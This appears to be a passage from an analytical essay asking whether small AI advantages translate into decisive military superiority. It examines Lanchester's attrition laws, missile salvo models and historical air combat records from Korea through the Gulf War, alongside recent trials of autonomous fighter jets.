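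The United States has several leading developers, so it would not have lost its whole lead by dropping one. But contractors would have had to replace the models, connect the new ones to their systems and test everything again. If that took longer than six months, the affected systems could have fallen behind Chinese ones with no change in either country's research.

Ruzic thinks the American problem is institutional, and that the Pentagon prioritises accuracy, reliability and compliance when it buys and gives too little weight to cost and speed. He contrasts this with Ukraine, where AI-guided Bumblebee drones funded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt had flown more than 1,000 combat missions by spring 2025. Western companies are learning from such flights, but mostly outside the Pentagon's programmes, so the lessons may be slow to reach American units.

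China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), has different problems. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the think tank RAND, analyses more than 100 articles published in PLA-affiliated journals between January 2024 and July 2025. Much of this work is about using AI to speed up the kill chain, the steps from detecting a target to striking it and checking the result. PLA authors complain that they lack realistic data, especially for underwater operations and complex air combat. They propose collecting more data in varied conditions, generating synthetic data and designing models that need fewer examples.

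Training is the other weakness the PLA's writers admit to. An article in the PLA's official newspaper compares AI to a violin, whose quality matters less than the player's skill. PLA officers often struggle to judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy forces and handle the unexpected, problems the PLA calls the "five incapables". Its researchers now worry that officers will also trust AI's mistakes, or overlook options the AI doesn't show them. Proposed remedies include standard AI courses and temporary postings to big civilian projects that use AI.

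Ruzic is much more impressed by China. He thinks it combines advanced technology with fast decisions and a tolerance for risk, though he admits he has to infer this from exercises, doctrine and other outward signs. Wang and colleagues found many reports of PLA units using AI to manage supplies, but only conceptual discussion in PLA publications of using it to speed up decisions or help drones cooperate. State television did report in January 2026 that researchers were testing swarms in which one operator controls more than 200 drones. The PLA may well avoid publishing anything about its best systems, and journals from mid-2025 are dated evidence about its forces in December 2026. Still, its admissions of weakness are credible, because armed forces have little reason to claim weaknesses they don't have.

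Neither country has clearly solved the adoption problem, so we can't infer from America's lead in models which force is ahead. Wang and colleagues suggest watching whether the PLA uses advanced AI to make up for its officers' shortcomings. If Biddle is right about 1991, such use could matter more than a better targeting model. An AI that told a brigade to dig its tanks in properly, and treated an outpost's silence as a warning, would have corrected both Iraqi mistakes in his simulation. Neither task obviously needs the best model, so a country could perhaps remove much of its rival's advantage with a year-old one.

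## Attrition models: how a quality edge grows in battle

The third premise is that some kind of fighting magnifies a small difference. The simplest candidate is attrition, in which two forces shoot at each other until one gives up or has nobody left. A side that kills slightly faster soon faces fewer enemies, so it takes less fire, keeps more of its own shooters and pulls further ahead. The British engineer Frederick Lanchester described this feedback with equations in 1914 and reprinted them in *Aircraft in Warfare* (Lanchester, 1916). Many combat simulations still use versions of them.

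### Two laws from two assumptions

Lanchester began with sword fighting. A swordsman can only fight the man in front of him, so sending twice as many men to one part of the field doesn't double the number who can fight at once. The battle is a series of duels. If Blue's men win 11 duels for every 10 they lose, Red loses 11 men for every 10 of Blue's throughout the battle. This is the linear law, under which a force's strength is its kill rate (how many enemy units each of its own units destroys in a given time) times its numbers.

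Guns let many men attack one. Suppose that every soldier can fire at every enemy, picks a new target as soon as the old one falls, and hits at a steady rate. Blue's losses then depend only on how many Reds are shooting and how well they shoot. Write *B* and *R* for the numbers still fighting, and *b* and *r* for the two sides' kill rates:

- Blue's losses per minute = *r* × *R*
- Red's losses per minute = *b* × *B*

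Dividing the first line by the second gives the price Blue pays for each Red unit it destroys, which is *rR*/*bB*. If Blue is winning, this price falls during the battle, because Red's numbers shrink faster than Blue's. Adding up the changing price over the whole fight (by integration) gives the square law:

*b* × (*B*₀² − *B*²) = *r* × (*R*₀² − *R*²)

Here *B*₀ and *R*₀ are the starting numbers. A force's strength is now its kill rate times the square of its numbers, and the side with the larger product wins a fight to the end.

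Lanchester used the law mainly to show what an army loses by dividing its forces. If 1,000 Blue soldiers meet 500 equally good Red soldiers, Blue wipes out the Reds and loses only 134 of its own. The remaining 866 can then destroy another 500 Reds, bringing Blue's total losses to 293. If all 1,000 Reds had fought together, the two sides would have been equal.

Modern weapons don't always follow the square law, as Lanchester knew. Gunners often fire into an area where they believe the enemy is, without seeing individual targets. The fewer soldiers there are in that area, the fewer the shells hit, so each side's losses depend on its own numbers as well as the enemy's. The number of soldiers a side loses for each enemy it kills then stays constant, and the linear law applies again. Lanchester also said the square law doesn't cover small forces that are hidden or dug in. That is a big exception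 for land warfare, and digging in was one of the two things the Iraqi brigade at 73 Easting failed to do properly.

### A 10 percent edge

Suppose 1,000 Blue units fight 1,000 Red units until one side is destroyed, and Blue's AI gives it a kill rate 10 percent higher than Red's. Under the linear law, Blue wins with about 91 units left. Under the square law, it wins with about 302 left, since 1,000 × √(1 − 1/1.1) ≈ 302.

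The square law magnifies the edge, but only modestly. It gives an exchange ratio of 1.43 to 1, compared with 1.1 to 1 under the linear law. In the toy formula used earlier, that corresponds to a steepness *k* of about 3.8 for this edge, far below the roughly 48 needed to match the coalition's tank losses in 1991.

Under the square law, Blue's survivors increase fastest with its kill-rate edge when the two sides are almost equal. A 1 percent edge leaves Blue with about 100 survivors, a 10 percent edge with 302, a doubled kill rate with 707 and a quadrupled one with 866. The first percentage point saves about 100 of Blue's units, while going from double to quadruple saves only 159. This supports the view that small AI leads matter.

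Lanchester's equations use averages, and he warned that they become unreliable when the numbers are small. Real fights also depend on who happens to hit whom first. If chance decides each kill, with the odds set by the two sides' remaining firepower, a side with a 10 percent edge wins about 57 percent of fights with ten units a side, 72 percent with 100 a side, and 97 percent with 1,000 a side. A small edge is therefore barely noticeable in a dogfight, but it could decide a battle between huge drone swarms almost every time, provided that all the drones on both sides can take part.

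Battles seldom go on until one side has nobody left. Commanders retreat or surrender well before that, and an early end removes most of the magnification:

| Red breaks off after losing | Blue's losses, square law | Blue's losses, linear law |
|---|---|---|
| 100 units | 90 | 91 |
| 300 units | 268 | 273 |
| 500 units | 436 | 455 |
| 800 units | 643 | 727 |
| all 1,000 units | 698 | 909 |

If Red retreats after losing 30 percent of its force, Blue has lost about 268 units to Red's 300, which is too small a gap to be decisive. The two laws' predictions of Blue's losses differ by only five units. The feedback has had little time to build up, because Red retreats in less than a fifth of the time Blue would need to destroy it.

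Retreating protects Red only temporarily if neither side can replace its losses. When the same two forces meet again, Blue starts the second battle with 732 units to Red's 700, and it still has the better kill rate. Under the square law, several short battles between the same units have the same result as one long battle. But if both sides can rebuild their forces to 1,000 between battles, Blue loses its lead in numbers each time. The magnification therefore matters more in a war fought with the weapons both sides have on the first day than in one that lasts for years.

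### Why numbers outweigh quality

The square law also makes a small quality edge easy to offset with numbers. If Blue's drones have a 10 percent higher kill rate, Red can make up for it without catching up in AI by fielding 49 extra drones for every thousand. That is only 4.9 percent more, and it is enough because 1,049² is about 1.1 × 1,000². Under the linear law, Red would need 10 percent more.

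Lanchester illustrated the square law with the machine gun. Suppose a machine-gunner does as much damage in a given time as 16 riflemen. Under the square law, it takes 250 machine-gunners to replace a battalion of 1,000 riflemen, rather than the 63 that the 16-to-1 ratio would suggest. The enemy has only a quarter as many targets, so it aims four times as much fire at each gunner. Each gunner therefore lasts a quarter as long and does the work of four riflemen instead of 16.

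Better weapons are worth more relative to numbers when both sides fire at areas instead of aiming at individuals, although this linear law magnifies a small edge less than the square law does. Lanchester imagined 100 machine-gunners and 1,200 riflemen firing this way at long range. The riflemen lose 16 men for every gunner they hit, and run out first. If they charge and lose half their number on the way, the remaining 600 can aim at individual gunners. The square law then gives them a strength of 600² = 360,000 against 16 × 100² = 160,000, and they win.

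An AI lead could make units harder to hit as well as raise their kill rate by 10 percent. In Lanchester's equations, lowering the enemy's kill rate by some factor helps as much as raising one's own by the same factor. Four separate 10 percent improvements, such as in aim, speed of fire, concealment and evasion, would multiply to a 1.46-fold advantage in relative kill rate. In a fight to the end under the square law against an equal Red force, Blue would then keep 563 of its 1,000 units, an exchange ratio of about 2.3 to 1. Red could offset this advantage with 21 percent more units.

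AI might also determine which side can aim its fire. Suppose both sides start with 1,000 units and take equal losses in the first minute, but Blue's AI finds individual targets while Red can only shell the area where Blue is. As Blue loses units, each Red shell hits fewer of them, while Blue's fire stays just as accurate. Blue destroys Red and has 500 units left. If both sides were aiming, Blue would need a 33 percent higher kill rate to end with that many. If slightly better software is what lets Blue aim rather than shell an area, that small difference could have the same effect as the higher kill rate. Red can try to counter this by hiding better or finding another way to locate Blue.

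Better AI could also increase the number of aircraft Blue can bring to a battle. Keeping 10 percent more of them in working order and in the right place would be worth as much as a 21 percent higher kill rate. This suggests that a country with a small lead might do better to apply it to maintenance, logistics and coordination than to aiming, though an older model may be good enough for those jobs.

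### The Me 262 and the swarm

*How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report, applies the square law to robotic aircraft. Its historical case is the Messerschmitt Me 262, the German jet fighter that entered service in 1944. According to ScienceBlog's summary of the report, *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, the jet was roughly nine times as lethal as the American propeller-driven P-51D Mustang. Under the square law, three times as many Mustangs would have been enough to cancel that edge, because 3² = 9.

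The same summary describes a future battle between 300 excellent autonomous fighters and 950 simpler ones, with the excellent ones again nine times as lethal. The smaller force has a strength of 9 × 300² = 810,000, and the larger force has a strength of 950² = 902,500. The simpler fighters win with about 304 left, after losing about 646 to destroy all 300 excellent ones.

The better fighters' nine-to-one advantage has to be a ratio of kill rates, not the exchange ratio ScienceBlog describes, in which they kill nine enemies for every one they lose. At that exchange ratio, 300 fighters could destroy 2,700 aircraft, and the opposing 950 would lose badly. The better fighters destroy only a little over two aircraft for each one they lose, because the other side has so many more shooters.

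Burdette and colleagues think the largest edge anyone could get against a sophisticated peer is probably about nine to one. If they are right, tripling one's numbers would reliably offset any lead in quality. But they infer this limit from one aircraft in 1945, which is thin evidence, and Aschenbrenner, who expects AI to compress decades of weapons research into a few years, would presumably reject it. The limit hardly matters for a small edge, which a rival can cancel with a few percent more aircraft. AI may also make those aircraft easier to get, because a robotic fighter needs no pilot or life support and by RAND's estimate would cost about a fifth as much as a crewed Chinese J-20. The RAND report therefore advises the US military to use AI in ways that exploit mass as well as deception.

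The swarm's victory also depends on all 950 aircraft fighting at once. Suppose they arrive in two waves of 475. Each wave has a strength of 475², or about 226,000, and the two strengths add up to only about 451,000. The 300 better fighters destroy both waves and have 200 left, even though neither side's aircraft have changed. A side whose AI was slightly better at coordinating attacks, or at catching the enemy's aircraft before they had gathered, could therefore gain far more than its kill rate would suggest. Faster aircraft with longer-range sensors might gain the same advantage without better AI, because they can choose when to fight.

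### Missile salvos

Unlike riflemen, ships fire many missiles at once, and the target tries to shoot them down. Wayne Hughes of the US Naval Postgraduate School published a model of such battles in 1995. In each exchange, the number of ships a side loses equals the number of accurate missiles fired at it minus the number it intercepts, with the result divided by the number of hits needed to sink a ship.

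Suppose two sides have ten ships each. Each ship fires four accurate missiles per salvo and intercepts 3.6 on average, and one hit sinks a ship. Each side faces 40 missiles, stops 36 and loses four ships. If side A instead intercepts four missiles per ship, an improvement of 11 percent, it stops all 40 and loses nothing, while side B still loses four ships. In the second salvo, B's six remaining ships can stop about 22 of A's 40 missiles, and the other 18 are more than enough to sink them all.

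| Interceptions per ship | A loses | B loses |
|---|---|---|
| A 3.6, B 3.6 | 4 ships in the first salvo | 4 ships in the first salvo |
| A 3.8, B 3.6 | 2 ships | all 10, in two salvos |
| A 4.0, B 3.6 | none | all 10, in two salvos |
| A 2.2, B 2.0 | all 10, in the first salvo | all 10, in the first salvo |
| A 4.4, B 4.0 | none | none |
| A 3.6, B 3.6, but A fires first | none | all 10, in two salvos |
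| A 4.0, B 3.6, but B has 11 ships | all 10, in two salvos | less than one ship |

This is far steeper than the square law. With 3.8 interceptions to 3.6, an edge of less than 6 percent, A sinks ten ships and loses two, which corresponds to a *k* of about 30 in the toy formula. The effect is so steep because the number of missiles that get through is a small difference between two large numbers.

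But the steep range is narrow. When every ship fires four missiles, a side that intercepts three per ship loses its whole fleet in the first salvo, and one that intercepts four loses nothing. Outside that range, a 10 percent edge makes no difference. At 2.2 interceptions to 2.0, both fleets sink, and at 4.4 to 4.0, neither loses a ship. A country would have to know its rival's defences very well to be confident that a small improvement would fall within the steep range. Both sides also have reason to stay out of that range, for example by buying more interceptors than they expect to need.

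Extra ships cancel the edge here too. B is totally defeated with ten ships, but with 11 it fires 44 missiles, four more than A can stop. It sinks four of A's ships in the first salvo and the rest in the second, and loses less than one of its own.

The results also depend on the assumption that a defence stops a fixed number of missiles, which is reasonable if the limit is how many targets a ship can engage at once. If a defence instead stops a fixed share of missiles, 95 percent for A and 90 percent for B, some always get through. A still wins, in about three salvos, but loses nearly four ships, for an exchange ratio of about 2.7 to 1 instead of 5 to 1. Real defences have both limits, so the true ratio probably lies between these two.

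Firing first helps even when the ships are identical. If A's missiles arrive before B has launched any, B loses four ships, and its other six can fire only 24 missiles, which A stops easily. An AI that found the enemy fleet a few minutes sooner could therefore be worth more than one that improved the interceptors. Few fleets have fought each other with missiles, so there is little evidence about how often small advantages matter this much in real battles.

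### Tests against real battles

Analysts have tested Lanchester's laws against three Second World War battles with unusually good daily records. They usually report the fit as R², which is 1 when a model predicts losses perfectly, 0 when it does no better than assuming average losses every day, and negative when it does worse than that. Besides the linear and square laws, they often test a logarithmic law, under which a side's losses depend on its own size and not the enemy's.

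| Battle | Square law | Linear law | Logarithmic law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iwo Jima, 1945 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Kursk, 1943 (units in combat) | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.54 |

The Iwo Jima figures come from a 2022 thesis by M. G. Stymfal, which Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) review in *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model*. The battle has been the strongest case for the square law since 1954, when J. H. Engel compared the law with the daily number of American troops on the island. The defenders fought almost to the last man, as the textbook version of the law requires. However, the daily record covers only the American side, and all three laws fit it well. The square law also fits even though the Japanese were dug in, which broke one of Lanchester's own conditions, so a good fit to one smooth curve is weak evidence for the reasoning behind the law.

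Liang and colleagues ran a harder test, in which they estimated the kill rates from earlier days and used them to predict the next day's strength. They did this in three ways, using all the earlier days, only the last two, or only the last three. On Iwo Jima, the square law's R² fell from 0.93 with all the earlier days to 0.74 and 0.57 with the shorter periods. At Kursk, where they had two weeks of data on both sides, R² was negative in all three versions, between −0.10 and −0.93 for the Soviet forces and between −0.61 and −9.96 for the German ones.

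Their own model did better, with an R² of at least 0.93 for the Americans on Iwo Jima, 0.98 for the Germans at Kursk and 0.24 to 0.37 for the Soviets. It predicts a side's strength from that side's own recent record and uses no figures for the enemy. This is a problem for the square law, which explains a side's losses entirely by the enemy's numbers. The enemy could still have mattered, because a side's earlier losses already reflect how many enemies there were and what they were doing.

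Kursk was an enormous tank battle, and many soldiers in the area weren't fighting on any given day. In *The effect of battle circumstances on fitting Lanchester equations to the Battle of Kursk*, Lucas and Dinges (2004) therefore counted only the units in combat. The table gives their figures, and the linear law fitted best. In *Fitting Lanchester equations to the battles of Kursk and Ardennes*, Lucas and Turkes (2004) combined troops, tanks, armoured carriers and artillery into one measure of strength and searched for the version of the equations that fitted best. Many versions fitted about equally well, which helps to explain why earlier researchers had disagreed.

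The evidence from the Ardennes campaign, which began with Germany's last big offensive in the west in December 1944, is no clearer. Bracken (1995), in *Lanchester models of the ardennes campaign*, used a new database to fit four models to about a month of fighting. Fricker (1998), in *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign*, improved the fitting method, used the whole campaign and added air attacks. He found that neither the linear nor the square law fitted. The data were closer to the logarithmic law, and a side's losses depended little on the enemy's numbers within the range that occurred in the campaign.

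In *Lanchester combat models*, MacKay thinks the square law should be expected to fit battle data poorly. The law describes constant slaughter without tactics, and accurate records are hard to keep in such conditions. Good records are more likely to describe many small engagements. This is a fair defence of the model as a way of thinking. But it also means that the law describes conditions that seldom occur in long campaigns, so a planner can't rely on a 302-unit surplus that appears only in those conditions.

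Evidence from more battles doesn't support the law either. The Dupuy Institute, which compiles data on historical combat, plotted the ratio of the two sides' numbers against the ratio of their losses in 628 engagements and found little relationship between them. The pattern for 1904 to 1991 looked much like the one for 1600 to 1900, although Lanchester thought that modern firearms had made concentration much more valuable. But a small force is more likely to fight if it has a strong position, which would hide some of the advantage of numbers in these data. Horwood, MacKay and Price, writing in the Royal Air Force's *Air Power Review*, found that data from several air campaigns didn't follow the law, even though Lanchester had expected it to work best in the air, where many aircraft can attack one from all directions. They also found that different rules applied to attackers and defenders.

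These results weaken the case that attrition turns a small AI edge into a decisive advantage. None of the tests isolates a 10 percent difference in quality, so they can't rule out that such differences grow. But where R² is about 0.3, as it was for many of the Ardennes models, the equations leave about 70 percent of the variation in losses unexplained. The effects of terrain, surprise, supplies and skill could easily outweigh a 10 percent edge.

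They also weaken the case for countering quality with numbers. Under the linear law, which fitted Kursk best, the 300 aircraft that are nine times as lethal would beat the 950 simple ones and have 194 left. RAND's result depends on the square law just as heavily as the hope that a small edge will grow does. A country that bought a large, simple air force because of that result would be betting that its aircraft could all find targets and fire at the same time.

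Even if the square law held in every small fight, it might not hold for the whole war. *Aggregation, Disaggregation, and the 3:1 Rules in Ground Combat* (Davis, 1995) divides a theatre of war into sectors and assumes that the square law governs the fighting within them. Whether the whole theatre follows a similar law depends on how quickly commanders learn what is happening, make decisions and move troops, compared with how long a breakthrough battle lasts. If Blue needs three days to break through a sector, Red reserves that arrive within a day may keep Blue's edge there from growing, but reserves that take a week will arrive after the sector has fallen.

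## Lopsided results in air combat

Fighter pilots often lose without firing, whereas in Lanchester's equations the losing side keeps shooting until its last unit is gone. *Trends in Air-to-Air Combat* (Stillion, 2015) cites a US Air Force analysis of 112 engagements over Vietnam, in which 80 percent of the aircrew shot down did not know an attack was coming. Gerd Barkhorn, a German pilot with 302 victories in the Second World War, estimated that 80 to 90 percent of his victims were also unaware.

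### What the first shot is worth

A small edge in detection can produce very one-sided results, but only if detection is predictable. Suppose Blue's radar finds enemy aircraft at 44 kilometres on average and Red's at 40, and whoever finds the other first wins. Blue would win every time if those ranges were fixed, but they vary with altitude, angle and weather. If each side's range has a standard deviation of 2 kilometres, Blue wins 92 percent of fights, an exchange ratio of nearly 12 to 1. If the standard deviation is 10 kilometres, Blue wins only 61 percent, and the ratio falls to about 1.6 to 1. The steepness *k* in the toy formula used earlier is about 26 in the first case and 5 in the second.

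The advantage of firing first also depends on how often shots hit. Suppose Blue always fires first, each shot hits with probability *q*, and a target that survives fires back once with the same chance of hitting. Blue's exchange ratio is then 1/(1 − *q*), which is 1.1 to 1 if 10 percent of shots hit, 2 to 1 at 50 percent and 5 to 1 at 80 percent. Blue does better still if the target doesn't notice the missed shot.

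Over a longer war, the winning side also gains experience. In *Adapting to Disruption*, Angevine (2020) mentions research indicating that most combat losses happened in a pilot's first ten missions. A force that loses few pilots soon has many who have flown more than ten, unless it sends them home.

### Korea and the problem of claims

Pilots overcount their victories in good faith, because they seldom watch a target all the way to the ground and two of them may shoot at the same aircraft. Between December 1950 and July 1951, according to Stillion, American F-86 pilots claimed 45 victories over Soviet-flown MiG-15s, but Soviet records show 19 losses. The Soviet pilots claimed 37 F-86s but had shot down 14. If each side had compared its claims with its own losses, the Americans would have thought they were winning by 3.2 to 1, and the Soviets by 1.9 to 1. The true ratio was 1.4 to 1 in the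 Americans' favour.

The F-86's kill ratio against the MiG over the whole war is still disputed. Taylor's *MIG Operations in Korea* gives the traditional 10 to 1, and the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *MiG Alley* gives about 8 to 1. A RAND summary quoted by the forum user streakeagle (2014) puts the ratio nearer 1.8 to 1, with just over 200 MiGs shot down against almost 800 claimed. But Weapons and Warfare cites post-Soviet sources that record 309 MiGs lost to F-86s, and Chinese archives that record another 224. If those numbers are right, and the Americans lost the 110 or so F-86s that RAND's figures imply, the ratio was nearly 5 to 1.

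Neither side had air-to-air missiles. The museum credits better-trained American pilots, and Taylor adds earlier combat experience and an excellent gunsight. But the MiGs could attack from high altitude and escape across the Chinese border. Korea therefore shows that good pilots can win by a fair margin in a comparable aircraft, but probably not by 10 to 1. Balloons to Drones' *The Korean War and the OODA Loop* recounts how the American fighter pilot John Boyd used the 10-to-1 figure to support his theory that faster decisions win fights. The figure is his most famous example, but it probably overstates the result at least twofold.

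### The Navy and the Air Force over Vietnam

From 1965 to 1968, American aircraft shot down 118 North Vietnamese MiGs and lost 55 of their own in air combat, a ratio of 2.1 to 1. Between August 1967 and February 1968, the Americans lost 18 aircraft to the MiG-21, the best North Vietnamese fighter, and shot down only five of the MiG-21s. Ground controllers guided the MiG-21s in at low altitude, and the pilots then climbed behind the American formations and made a single fast pass.

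American missiles also performed far worse than tests had predicted. In tests, the radar-guided Sparrow was projected to hit 71 percent of the time and the heat-seeking Sidewinder 65 percent. In combat, the Sparrow hit about 8 percent of the time and the Sidewinder about 15 percent. Angevine explains that the testers had mostly fired at drones flying steadily at high altitude, many with artificially strengthened radar returns, and had blamed failures on poor maintenance or badly run tests.

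When the United States stopped bombing North Vietnam in late 1968, both services had time to respond. The Navy opened its Top Gun school, where experienced pilots taught others to fight aircraft that resembled MiGs. The Air Force mostly tried to improve its equipment. Both services flew versions of the F-4 Phantom against the same enemy, so the fighting of 1972 is about as close to an experiment on training as air warfare offers:

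| | Navy | Air Force |
|---|---|---|
| MiGs shot down and aircraft lost, 1967–68 | 9 and 6 (13 months) | 27 and 24 (6 months) |
| MiGs shot down and aircraft lost, 1972–73 | 24 and 2 | 48 and 24 |
| New air combat training | Top Gun, from 1969 | A squadron playing the enemy, from October 1972 |
| Newest Sidewinder | 23 kills from 50 shots | 4 kills from 31 attempts |
| Main missile | Sidewinder, 23 of 24 kills | Sparrow, 30 of 48 kills |
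| Formation | Two aircraft | Four aircraft |
| Pilots | Came back for several cruises | Went home after a year or 100 missions |

The Navy's kill ratio rose from 1.5:1 to 12:1, while the Air Force's rose from 1.1:1 to only 2:1. Two more losses would have halved the Navy's later ratio, but luck is unlikely to explain the whole gap. With the Air Force's later win rate of two-thirds, Navy crews would have had about a 1 in 400 chance of winning at least 24 of their 26 fights, as they did.

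The rest of the table shows why the Navy's results can't all be credited to Top Gun. The Navy had a much better Sidewinder, which the Air Force couldn't use because its launchers and electronics were incompatible. Air Force crews had also become less experienced. The service's average fighter pilot over North Vietnam had more than 500 hours in his type of aircraft in 1965 and 240 by mid-1968. Top Gun also had few places and took only top performers, who might have done well anyway (Hankins, 2018). The Navy aces Randy Cunningham and Willie Driscoll were involved with the school but had never been its students.

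Some of the differences were themselves a result of training. Two-thirds of the Sparrow missiles that the two services fired malfunctioned. Top Gun instructors told students to avoid the Sparrow, while Air Force crews kept trusting it. The Navy's radar controllers on ships off the coast also worked closely with Top Gun pilots and knew what information the pilots needed and when.

The effect of warning is easier to estimate. In late July 1972 the Air Force opened Teaball, a centre that combined radar tracks with intercepted enemy radio traffic and told American pilots where the MiGs were. From then on, the Air Force's kill ratio was almost 4 to 1, which implies that it had been about 1.4 to 1 earlier in the year. Of the six aircraft the Air Force lost to MiGs after Teaball opened, at least three went down while Teaball wasn't working. Better warning may therefore have nearly tripled the ratio.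 The Navy's ratio was still about three times the Air Force's ratio with Teaball, a gap that training, missiles, tactics and experience together have to explain.

Air Force crews interviewed after the war named the Navy's training as the most important reason for its success, and Angevine agrees. The Air Force was part of the same military and had every reason to copy that training, but didn't do so in time. Many Air Force officers thought their service kept its four-aircraft formation partly because the alternative was closely associated with the Navy. An advantage in skill can evidently last for years even when nobody keeps it secret.

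### The Bekaa Valley and Iraq

In June 1982, the Israeli Air Force destroyed 19 Syrian anti-aircraft missile batteries in Lebanon's Bekaa Valley and then shot down 82 Syrian MiGs without losing a fighter, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The Italian Ministry of Defence's *Airpower in 20th Century* puts Syrian losses in air combat at about 90 over three days, also with no Israeli losses. Even if the Israelis overclaimed as badly as the pilots in Korea, they shot down more than 30 aircraft without losing any in air combat.

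The Israelis combined several advantages. MiGFlug's *Operation Mole Cricket 19*, a blog post by a company that sells fighter-jet flights, says that Israeli jamming cut the Syrian pilots off from their ground controllers. A radar plane, the E-2C Hawkeye, guided Israeli fighters towards the MiGs from the side, where the MiGs' radar warning receivers couldn't detect them. Israel's F-16s carried the AIM-9L, a new Sidewinder missile that could hit an aircraft from any direction, whereas older Sidewinders had to be fired from behind. Because the Israelis had all these advantages at once, nobody can say how much each one mattered, but the Syrians were probably in a worse position than the Americans over Vietnam without Teaball.

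Coalition pilots shot down 33 Iraqi aeroplanes in the 1991 Gulf War and lost one F/A-18 to an Iraqi MiG-25. During the first three days, when the Iraqis were still trying to defend their airspace, the ratio was 11 to 1. Stillion thinks the Iraqi Air Force was probably better equipped, relative to the Americans, than the North Vietnamese had been. Many of its pilots had also fought against Iran.

He gives much of the credit to the E-3 Sentry, a large radar plane. In 27 of the 33 victories, its crew found and identified the enemy before the fighter pilots did, typically at 130 kilometres. The fighters' own radars detected targets at 78 kilometres on average. In one case, a warning from the smaller E-2C came only 45 seconds before two supersonic MiG-21s would have reached a group of F/A-18s. The Americans shot both down within 20 seconds.

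The radar planes also let coalition pilots tell friend from foe. Friendly aircraft carry transponders that answer a coded signal, but these can fail. Coalition aircraft flew more than 1,300 combat missions over Iraq on the first day, and the Iraqis flew just over 100 fighter sorties. If 5 percent of the coalition's transponders failed, an aircraft that didn't answer was almost as likely to be friendly as Iraqi. Over Vietnam, this uncertainty had made pilots close in until they could see the target, which wasted the range of their missiles, and they scored only two confirmed kills from beyond visual range. In 1991 the E-3 crews could watch Iraqi aircraft taking off, so they knew which aircraft were hostile. Coalition pilots made 16 of their 33 kills from beyond visual range and never shot down a friendly aircraft.

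Missiles had also improved. About 51 percent of the Sparrows fired by the US Air Force succeeded, compared with 8 to 11 percent over Vietnam, and the success rate for Sidewinders rose from less than 20 percent to 67 percent. Better training helped, but close-range flying skill mattered less than it had in Vietnam, since only four of the 33 fights involved much manoeuvring. The coalition's enormous numbers also helped, so the 33 to 1 ratio doesn't reflect quality alone.

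### AI pilots

In August 2020, a program built by the company Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated gunfights. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, organised the contest, called AlphaDogfight. The simulation gave the program its opponent's exact position, so the opponent could never surprise it. By contrast, most of the aircrew shot down in Stillion's Vietnam example hadn't known an attack was coming.

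The US Air Force has since let AI fly a real jet, the X-62A, a modified F-16 with safety pilots on board. In dogfight trials, the opposing aircraft came within 600 metres of each other at about 1,900 kilometres an hour, and the safety pilots never had to switch the AI off, according to The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Begins Upgrade Program to Expand Autonomy Testing* (2025). The trials were good evidence that the AI could fly safely in a close fight, but much weaker evidence that AI would win an air war, since close fights were already rare in 1991.

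The X-62A's more recent tests are closer to what decided the fighting over Iraq. In April 2026, an AI flew 27 intercepts in eight flights against a real T-38 training jet, using live data from an infrared sensor. Earlier tests relied heavily on simulated sensor data, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026). An infrared sensor emits no signal that could warn the target, so software that uses it well could help a pilot fire first.

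The Air Force is also buying uncrewed jets that will fly alongside its crewed fighters. In July 2026 one of them, Anduril's YFQ-44A, fired a radar-guided AIM-120 missile at a target that existed only in software. *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test* (Singsit, 2026) describes an October flight in which an F-22 pilot directed a YFQ-44A. General Atomics' YFQ-42A then fired its first AIM-120, also at a digital target. *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile And Did It From Its Weapons* (Rogoway, 2026) reports that both aircraft are in production and that the Air Force wants at least 500 by 2032. Humans still oversee weapons release.

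The Australian Department of Defence (2025) says its MQ-28A Ghost Bat destroyed a real jet-powered target drone while working with a radar plane. Turkey's Kizilelma has also shot down a target drone, though The War Zone's *Turkey’s Fighter-Like Kizilelma Drone Shot Down Aerial Target With Radar-Guided Missile* questions how much crewed jets were controlling it.

A win in a simulation shows that a program can choose good moves when the world behaves like the simulation. The Sparrow's history shows how much can depend on that condition. In the simple model above, a side that always fires first wins by 3.4 to 1 if 71 percent of its missiles hit, the rate predicted by tests, but its advantage almost disappears at the 8 percent achieved in combat. An AI trained against targets that don't jam, hide or fire back could likewise do worse in combat than in simulation.

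Simulations of air warfare are hard to check because there is little real combat to compare them with. *Air Dominance Through Machine Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2020) trained AI to plan highly simplified attacks on air defences. The AI learned to coordinate strike aircraft with jammers and decoys. But few real missions of this kind have taken place, and almost all succeeded, so there is little evidence about what causes failure.

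Even perfect dogfighting might give little advantage, because the newest short-range missiles can turn towards an aircraft behind the one that launched them, and a pilot under attack will often have time to fire back. Stillion therefore expects many close fights between capable enemies to destroy both aircraft, with exchange ratios near 1 to 1. A small AI edge would probably help more with combining sensor data and identifying targets. Stillion cites a 2005 RAND study of simulated air combat in which pilots who shared data over a network had more than twice the kill ratio of pilots who could only talk by radio.

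AI could also change the value of experience. Each new pilot has to survive their own first ten missions, but software that has learned from such missions can be installed in every aircraft. The side with slightly better software might then start a war with no beginners, provided that the software was trained in conditions similar to those of the war.

### India and Pakistan, May 2025

The air battle between India and Pakistan on 7 May 2025 is the best recent test of these ideas in combat between comparable air forces. About 110 aircraft took part in darkness, and both sides stayed in their own airspace. Pakistan's Chinese-made J-10C fighters shot down at least one of India's French-made Rafales with a Chinese PL-15 missile.

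RUSI's *Key Questions about the India-Pakistan Aerial Clashes* warns that few official statements from either country can be taken at face value. Pakistan claimed to have shot down six aircraft, including three Rafales and a large drone, according to The Wire. India has acknowledged losing fighters but has not acknowledged losing a Rafale. France's air chief said he had seen evidence that India lost three aircraft, including a Rafale and a Russian-made Sukhoi. Three is probably the safest figure, about 4 percent of the roughly 70 aircraft that Pakistani officials say India deployed.

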